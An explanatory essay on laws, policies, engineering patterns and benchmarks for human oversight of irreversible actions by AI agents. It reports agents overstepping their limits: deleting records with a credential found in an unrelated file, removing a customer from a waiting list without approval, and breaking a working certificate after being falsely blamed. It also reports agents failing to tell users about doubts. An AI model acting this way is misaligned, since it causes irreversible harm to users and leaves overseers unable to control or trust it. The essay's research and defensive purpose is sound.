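A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case,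 a low score led to a refusal in almost every instance.

Under the ruling, a bank employee's signature isn't enough to show that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities had already advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the court didn't say how often reviewers must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed GDPR amendments were still being negotiated when the AI Act changes passed.

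Both laws leave out many irreversible decisions. Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include routine programming. Even in Europe, neither law would normally require a person's approval before an agent deletes a firm's booking records, as one did at PocketOS.

### Nuclear weapons and other uses of force

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty, doesn't define "control" and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it would be satisfied even if a president had ten minutes to make that decision in response to a machine's false warning.

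In 1983, Petrov judged whether a warning was real, a step that comes before any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 had gone further than the Lima statement by promising to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as those critical to carrying it out.

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule is based on the severity of using force, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon.

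Senior officials have to review most of these weapons before formal development and again before the military can use them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could let a missile sink the ship. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it has to end the attack or seek further instructions. That is a sensible default because an attack can't be undone, and someone can still order it later.

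### Australia's guidance on agents

On 4 June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced guidance for government bodies that directly mentions irreversible actions. Under one part of it, *Whole of AI lifecycle*, agencies must keep a person in or on the loop, and the listed measures include "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions". An agency must also make a named person accountable for what its AI agents do. Despite the word "must", DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes the document as best-practice guidance.

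Letting agencies choose whether a person must approve each action (in the loop) or only watches (on the loop) is risky when actions are fast and irreversible, because an official who is only watching can't intervene in time.

In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, issued broader advice with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) recommends human approval "where the cost of error is high", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Its examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. It also advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. In July, ASD (2026) again based the need for approval on severity, recommending it for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

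An incident in August shows why reversibility needs its own test. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list, an unintended way of carrying out its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Few people would have called a waiting list high-risk beforehand. In response, ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to keep a person in the loop.

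| Rule | When it applies | What a person must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses (severity) | Understand, override and stop the system | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person check | A biometric match (severity) | Two people separately verify the match | Law; applies from December 2027, with exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Reconsider the decision and change it | Law, already in force |
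| US-China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons (severity) | Control the decision, in an undefined sense | Political statement |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons (severity) | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | US military policy |
| DTA's guidance | Irreversible or high-risk actions | Intervene | Best practice for Australian agencies |

### Delayed deletion

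These rules mostly concern what a person can do about a decision, but engineers can also make the decision itself easier to undo. With delayed deletion, a delete command hides an item at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which its owner can restore it. Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard, and after the PocketOS incident it began delaying those sent by software too.

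The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. Suppose owners notice half of all wrong deletions within two days, and their chance of noticing each remaining one stays the same from day to day. A two-day delay would save half of the wrongly deleted data, a week would save 91 per cent, and 30 days would save nearly all of it. Records that people open once a year need a much longer delay.

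Hiding the data immediately helps because people notice what they can no longer use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this with encryption keys, whose loss makes all the data they protect unreadable. When a customer deletes a key, AWS waits 7 to 30 days before destroying it. The key stops working immediately, so a program that still needs it fails while the key can still be recovered.

Delayed deletion protects against an agent only if the agent can't shorten the delay or empty the bin. It is also the wrong design for some decisions. Someone who asks a company to delete her medical file may want it gone before a hacker can steal it, and the GDPR generally requires companies to honour such requests "without undue delay".

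### Backups and credentials

A backup in the same place as the original, or under the same password, is likely to disappear with it. It is safer to keep copies in a separate account that the agent can't log into. Some storage services can also lock a file for a fixed period, so that not even the account's owner can delete it.

A backup restores only the data it contains, as it was when the backup was made. If a firm backs up its database every midnight, it will lose up to 24 hours of records in a deletion, and 12 hours on average. Restoring the database also won't recall emails the agent has already sent.

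Limits on an agent's credentials can prevent the deletion. DTA's *Design*, another part of the Australian guidance, says each agent should have its own identity, with access only to the tools and information it needs and no way to give itself more access. An agent that cleans up a test system could have a password that works only there. The service would then reject a command to delete live data, regardless of why the agent sent it.

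PocketOS's agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, so a firm also has to keep other people's credentials where the agent can't read them. The firm may be able to separate permissions that usually come together. For example, an agent that can move files into a bin but can't empty it can still do most clerical work.

The same guidance recommends automatic rollbacks and kill switches. A kill switch stops further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. It can make matters worse if it stops the agent after money has left one account but before it has reached the other.

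### Compensating actions and the order of steps

When a program can't restore the exact earlier state, its designers can pair each action with another that makes up for it. Database engineers call a series of such pairs a saga. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order. For example, a travel agent program that has booked a hotel and then a flight might cancel the flight and then the hotel when it can't get theatre tickets.

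The order of the original steps determines how much this costs. Suppose cancelling the hotel is free, cancelling the flight costs £40, and the theatre tickets cost £120 and are non-refundable. Each booking has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, and the trip is worth taking only if all three succeed. If the program buys the tickets first, then the flight, then the hotel, failed trips cost the customer an average of £23.76 per attempt. If it books the hotel first, then the flight, then the tickets, the average is £3.24.

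If a trip needs two non-refundable bookings, only one can come last, but the program can sometimes put a temporary hold on one while it makes the other. If neither seller offers holds, some risk remains, and the customer should know about it before the program buys anything.

### Why a better plan comes too late

The customer might also change her mind halfway through. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues study agents that receive new instructions from users while working. They separate the agent's memory from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always restore the memory to an earlier point, but it can undo changes in the world only if there is an action that reverses them.

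Suppose the customer wants to go to Lyon instead of Paris. If the agent has only read timetables, the change costs nothing. If it has saved an itinerary, it can delete the file. If it has booked a flight, it has to pay the £40. If it has bought the theatre tickets, it cannot get the £120 back.

A better planner might have bought the tickets later. But once the agent has bought them, even the best possible planner can choose only among the outcomes that are still reachable, and the money is gone in all of them. It could still avoid adding to the loss, for instance by not booking a Paris hotel as well.

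Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for limiting avoidable waste. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to just before it, compensates for what it can and continues from there. In 1,008 runs of simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the rule produced results as good as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

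They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that change nothing or have exact inverses. From this, they conclude that a task with a ratio of 0.8 will involve at least 20 costly actions in every 100 on average, but that follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

### Whether agents know when not to act

An agent that recognised when to stop would need fewer outside controls. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. The change might be a missing detail in the request, a broken tool or a conflict between two records. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and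 one that chooses at random gets at most 25 per cent.

The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. A model's skill at the tasks had little to do with whether it declined them when it should. Some agents declined only after doing the damage. For example, when a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem.

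About half of the pairs ask only for information, so the overall score doesn't directly measure restraint before irreversible actions. The researchers also ran each task only once per model and finished in May 2026, before the current leading models came out.

Newer models do better on at least one narrow test. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. When the search results showed one of them and gave the total as two, 36 earlier agents went ahead with a cancellation in 54 per cent of runs. When the results listed both, they went ahead in 20 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never went ahead in either case.

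But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, those three models had no reason to be cautious and acted in at least 93 per cent of runs. A search that lists every match is therefore a safeguard that is easy to add, and it works for weaker models too.

### Blocking actions that have no way back

A separate program can block any action that nobody could undo, instead of relying on the agent's judgement. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is one such program. For each type of action, a person records in advance which other action would reverse it and how completely. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a series of steps that would undo the action and scores each step from 0 to 1. It blocks the action if the lowest score in the series is below 0.8. For example, it blocks a booking if a cancellation fee would make the booking only 70 per cent recoverable.

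Kang and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, company and safeguard. The score, called reward, is the average success at the customer's task.

| | Models that did better with POLAR | Range of changes in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
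| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

POLAR helped in eight of 18 combinations. In the airline tests, it helped the four weakest models and made the two strongest worse. The largest loss was in retail, where the reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

A likely reason is that customers often want actions that can't be reversed. A shopper who asks to cancel an order has authorised the cancellation, even if nobody can reinstate the order. POLAR measures whether an action can be undone, but not whether the customer asked for it. The researchers also built a version that asks the customer for confirmation instead of refusing. This seems better suited to shops, but they have no verified results for it.

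Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking and one that does nothing may both fail the task and get the same score. The results therefore show how much useful work blocking prevents more clearly than how much harm it prevents.

### A confirmation gate

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured damage directly. Each of its 365 tasks starts with correct work. Someone or something then falsely blames that work for a problem elsewhere, and the agent has no way to check the claim. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate's link to the site even though it had recognised that doing so would break secure connections.

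After each run, the researchers replayed a fixed set of ordinary events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, which would all succeed if the agent had left the correct work alone. The main measure is the share of runs in which at least one event fails, so a small fault counts as much as total destruction.

They then tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs:

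| Remedy | Runs with any damage | Average share of events that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| A written rule: present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| A gate that holds destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% | 8.9% |

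The confirmation gate cut the share of damaged runs by 72 per cent. The agent could also pass the gate by citing evidence, so this figure doesn't measure how well people review destructive actions. The written rule did nearly as well on its own, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the agent look for evidence. Unlike a rule, though, a gate doesn't rely on the model to comply, so it still works on an agent that has already accepted the blame.

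All of the accusations were false, so a gate that blocked every change would have had a perfect score. Real complaints are often justified, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the gate would delay a necessary repair, which is similar to the false block rate in the earlier review example.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules for their models address irreversible harm more directly than most laws do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions and states that the moment before such an action is generally when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making its choices clear and reversible and continuing other work in the meantime.

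The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its models, tell them to stay within the scope the user has agreed to. When the user's intention is unclear, the models should minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

These documents describe how developers want models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that written rules can still prevent a lot of damage, at least when the task instructions include them. A firm that uses an agent for work it can't undo needs both written rules and a control outside the model.

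### What the safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback of requiring approval is delay. An hour-long job takes three hours if the agent asks for approval four times and waits half an hour for each answer. If the agent can leave its irreversible steps until the end and present them together, it waits once and finishes in an hour and a half. The reviewer also has fewer prompts to read.

A less obvious drawback is that people and agents take more risks when they believe they can undo their actions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a restore tool and told them the action was reversible. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the sign of a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs, which left the user with no reason to use the restore tool in the rest.

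Extra risk-taking can cancel out the benefit of being able to undo actions. Suppose a team lets its agents take ten times as many risky actions because it can now restore the data, but restoration works only 80 per cent of the time. If ten times as many actions go wrong and a fifth of them do permanent damage, the team suffers twice as much permanent damage as it did when it couldn't restore anything.

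Teams often don't know how well their recovery works. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's main database. GitLab had five methods of backup or replication, and none was working reliably or had been set up properly. It recovered from a copy that another engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, but lost the changes made since then.

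The only way to find out whether a restoration works is to carry one out, preferably on a spare system and with the staff who would have to do it in an emergency. Even 30 successful drills in a row would show only that restoration fails less than about 10 per cent of the time, by the rule of three.
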